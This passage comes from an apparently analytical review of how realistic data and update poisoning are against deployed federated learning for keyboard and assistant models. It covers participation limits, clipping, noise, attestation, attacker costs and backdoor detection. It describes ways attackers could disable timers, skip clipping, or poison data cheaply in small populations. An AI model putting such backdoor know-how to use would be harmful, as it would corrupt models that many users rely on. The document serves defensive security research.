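| English, UK | 2.38 million | 980 | 226 | 4 | 366 rounds |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 526 | 3 | 648 rounds |
| English, US | 13 million | 2,800 | 371 | 7 | 2,000 rounds |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 909 | 3 | 2,554 rounds |

If devices were sampled uniformly, an attacker with 100 phones would appear in about 5% of rounds in the US and 54% in Portugal, though each malicious update would be one of 6,500. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) explains that the device populations are estimates because Google does not track or log the devices.

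Apple has published less. Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, describe a model that chooses which app should handle a request to Apple's virtual assistant. They simulated training with 1,000 to 150,000 devices per round and found that 5,000 to 10,000 tended to work well. They don't state how many devices took part in each round of the live training, and the paper has the placeholder "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" where the number of eligible devices should be. They tested the finished model on about 15 million devices.

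Other applications have fewer devices. *Population Expansion for Training Language Models with Private Federated Learning* (2023) notes that large rounds are easy with hundreds of millions of devices but hard when few devices can take part. The same number of compromised devices makes up a larger share of a small population.

### Limits on repeat participation

Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee when each person contributes rarely. Gboard therefore uses a timer on each phone to make it wait for a set period before taking part again. This period was between one and six days for the models above and their predecessors. Xu and colleagues call the resulting gap the minimum separation and measure it in rounds.

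If the minimum separation is $s$ rounds and the attacker controls $K$ phones that obey the timer, then over a long run

$$\text{attack frequency} \le \frac{K}{s}$$

In the Spanish model, a phone's turns are at least 526 rounds apart, so one phone can attack in at most one of every 526 rounds. Even if the server picks each phone as soon as it becomes eligible, the attacker needs at least 53 phones to attack in every tenth round and at least 526 to attack in every round.

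The separation can't exceed the population divided by the number of phones per round, because the server would run out of eligible phones. The rule therefore gives less protection in small populations. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the ceiling is 153 rounds. In Spain, where the ceiling is 647 rounds, lengthening the timer from one day to six raised the separation from 313 rounds to 526.

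In Spain, the separation is close to the average wait, so even a phone that is always available can take part only about 1.2 times as often as the average phone. In the US, such a phone could take part more than five times as often as the average phone.

This limit is meant to protect privacy, however, and the phone's own software enforces it with a timer. An attacker who alters that software could disable the timer, and a server that doesn't track devices can't check when a phone last took part. The timer therefore limits data poisoning, which doesn't alter the training software, more reliably than it limits update poisoning. Clipping has the same weakness, because in the published algorithms each phone clips its own update. Xu and colleagues say that their privacy guarantee covers "well-behaved clients".

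The noise gives some further protection. If $C$ is the clipping bound, the noise added to the sum of the updates has a standard deviation of $7C$ for each weight. A malicious update within the bound moves the sum by at most $C$, which is a seventh of the noise's standard deviation in the direction of the update. The noise would outweigh one such update, but updates that push in the same direction add up over many rounds.

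The formal privacy guarantee gives almost no assurance against backdoors at these settings. For several of the Gboard models, $\varepsilon$ is about 9. At that value, the bound from Xie, Li and colleagues allows a single device to cut the loss on the backdoor task to about a ten-thousandth of its original value, though a real device would probably achieve far less.

### Appearing more often than chance

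Deployed servers don't sample phones uniformly. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) notes that phones are available only at certain times, which limits the server's control over who takes part. In one mainly American population, the number of participating devices varied fourfold over a day.

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, measured the resulting imbalance in participation on Gboard. They trained a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of 35.5 million available phones, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected.

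Those 3,000 rounds contained 19.5 million turns, an average of 0.55 per available phone. The phones that took part averaged 2.3 turns each, about four times as many. An attacker whose phones are nearly always available could therefore be selected much more often than the sampling formula predicts.

Apple's system leaves more of the choice to the device. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a device downloads a list of tasks and picks one at random, with probabilities set by the server. An attacker who altered the device's software could ignore those probabilities and always pick the task they want to poison. In Google's older system, the server selects from the devices that check in, but an attacker could still try to check in under many false identities.

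Device attestation, which Apple's and Google's systems both use, is the main protection against both problems. The device has to supply evidence that it is genuine, which stops one computer from posing as thousands of phones. Depending on what the evidence covers, it may also reveal altered software. Attestation can't verify the data on a genuine phone, so an attacker who buys real phones and types misleading text on them would still pass.

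It is harder to limit how often a device takes part without identifying the device. In *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023) propose anonymous authentication with a rate limit, so that a device can prove it is genuine only a certain number of times. Their design, from Apple, also lets devices prove that their contributions are valid without revealing them. These proofs could be used to enforce a clipping bound that devices currently apply themselves.

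### Gboard's newer system

Google has since changed what the phones send. In the system Daly and colleagues describe, each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Servers then train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a processor that release data only to approved programs. The operator can't read the data, and outsiders can inspect which programs can access it.

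The paper presents this change as an improvement in privacy and efficiency, but the change should also rule out many of the attacks in this literature. A phone that never computes an update can't scale up, project or mask one, and it can't skip clipping, which now happens on the server. It also can't refit a trigger to each new version of the model, because it uploads its data before training starts, but it can still poison that data.

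The new system also controls participation much more tightly. Daly and colleagues compared two English models after 5,000 rounds:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Most turns for one phone | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between turns | 561 | 1,822 |

The older model trained for about 100 rounds a day, so attacking once every 100 rounds would have meant attacking about once a day. With a separation of 561 rounds between one phone's turns, keeping up that rate takes at least six phones. In the newer system it takes at least 19, and being available at the right times no longer helps, because the server decides when to use each upload. A malicious upload can still influence training up to three times without the phone returning.

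### How many devices an attacker could control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most research assumes far too many compromised clients. Leading attack papers assume that up to 25% of clients are compromised. Gboard has roughly one billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into their software, rent access to phones that are already compromised, or hijack a popular app. The attacker would have to evade malware scanners and attestation checks, and might need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with each change to the app. Anyone with such access could make money more directly through stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach more than 10% of clients would probably control the server too, and wouldn't need malicious clients.

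Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider at most 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, not from measurements of real networks of compromised phones. The cost of reaching them depends on the size of the population. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, but 0.01% of the Portuguese population in the table is 83 phones, or about $2,000. That price would not deter an attacker, though the labour and the risk of detection might.

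The experiments in the paper concern untargeted attacks, which try to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. Under plain averaging, the introduction gives these accuracies:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

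Shejwalkar and colleagues call even plain averaging highly robust. That description fits their data-poisoning results better than their update-poisoning results, which show losses of nine or ten points. A later passage gives different losses for handwriting, about five points from data poisoning and two from update poisoning.

Their case is stronger for servers with a defence. At the shares they consider realistic, norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss to one point or less. They also ran the strongest update-poisoning attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and clipping lost less than five points. They favour clipping because it takes little computation, whereas Multi-Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of clients per round.

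Part of their explanation is that small samples often contain no attacker. They sampled 25 to 50 clients per round. If 0.1% of clients are attackers, a sample of 50 contains at least one attacker in only 5% of rounds. With the same share, a Gboard round of 6,500 phones contains at least one more than 99% of the time, so any protection there has to come from dilution, clipping and noise.

### Does the conclusion extend to backdoors?

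The argument about cost applies whatever the attacker wants to do with the phones. Dilution also applies to any task, since one clipped update among 6,500 has little influence. Sun and colleagues found that a smaller attacker share weakened a backdoor on common handwriting, which is consistent with dilution.

The accuracy results are much less relevant to backdoors. Training on any honest client's data counteracts an attack on overall accuracy, but almost none of that data counteracts an edge-case backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues also measure only overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves intact. They score each attack by the model's highest accuracy in any round, whereas a backdoor matters if it is present in the version the operator releases.

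According to the paper's appendix, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, while untargeted attacks based on label flipping have no effect even on an undefended system. The researchers chose to study untargeted attacks partly because these are harder to carry out, so a system that resists them could still be open to an easier attack.

Researchers also disagree about who the attacker is. In slides on Neurotoxin, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker with a bot farm whose activity a company uses to train its models. The attacker wants the model to recommend hate speech to users with a particular pattern of behaviour. Someone who already runs bots for another purpose doesn't face the full cost of building a network of devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators already keep fake accounts out, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts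 should fix its attestation before it deploys federated learning. Their conclusion therefore depends on attestation working well.

### Hospitals and banks

Federated learning among organisations works very differently from federated learning on phones. Daly and colleagues mention hospitals that train on medical records and banks that train models to detect fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe such groups as having between two and 100 members, all of which take part in every round. If members have equal weight, one malicious member contributes 20% of every average in a group of five and 2% in a group of 50. Experiments with an attacker in every round are therefore realistic for these groups, although they greatly exaggerate what a few phones could do.

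The members know one another, though, and are bound by contracts. If a server can read individual updates, it can compare each member's contributions over time, and investigators can ask a suspect for its data and training records. FedMAST, which needs five appearances to score a client, would have a score for each member after five rounds. Secure aggregation would remove much of this advantage.

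Shejwalkar and colleagues consider update poisoning impractical in this setting because an outsider would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there, while a dishonest member would risk legal action. They add that large data breaches are usually brief and steal information without changing the victim's systems. But a brief intrusion could be enough if it coincided with training, since the Neurotoxin attack needed only 40 consecutive rounds in some tests. Contracts also do little to deter an intruder who isn't a party to them.

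In tests, data poisoning by the organisations' customers or patients had no effect on overall accuracy, even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread across the members or concentrated in a few. As with phones, this doesn't show whether a backdoor would work. A hospital can at least inspect its own records for false labels, which the operator of a phone network can't do.

Daly and colleagues describe Intel's OpenFL, which can run each member's training on protected hardware (a trusted execution environment) so that the server can check the code before it accepts the update. This prevents a member from altering the training procedure but not from supplying false data.

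### Evidence of real attacks

Xu, Daly, Paulik and their colleagues report no backdoor attacks in their accounts of Gboard and Apple's system. However, these papers are about engineering and privacy, and an operator that discovered an attack might not publish it. Shejwalkar and colleagues base their conclusion on costs and simulations, not on a record of attempted attacks.

How much the lack of a report reveals depends on how likely a successful attack would be to become public. Let $p$ be the probability that an attack succeeded, before considering whether anyone has reported one, and $r$ the probability that a successful attack would lead to a public report. Without a report, the probability becomes

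$$\frac{p\,(1-r)}{1-p\,r}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. An attack that ruined the keyboard's suggestions would be obvious, so $r$ might be 90%, and the absence of a report would lower the probability to about 1%. For a hidden backdoor, $r$ might be only 5%, and the probability would fall only to 9.5%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the absence of a report is better evidence against crude sabotage than against backdoors.

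Ordinary product testing is unlikely to raise $r$ much. Before releasing a model, Google compares it with the current one on live users. In the test Daly and colleagues describe, each group contained 3.5 million devices, and the main measures included typing speed and how often people corrected words. A backdoor that changed the suggestion after one rare phrase would hardly affect either measure.

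Operators could learn more by trying to insert a harmless backdoor into their own systems, using a known number of test phones under the normal selection rules. Google has audited a production keyboard model for memorised user data, so tests of this general kind are feasible.
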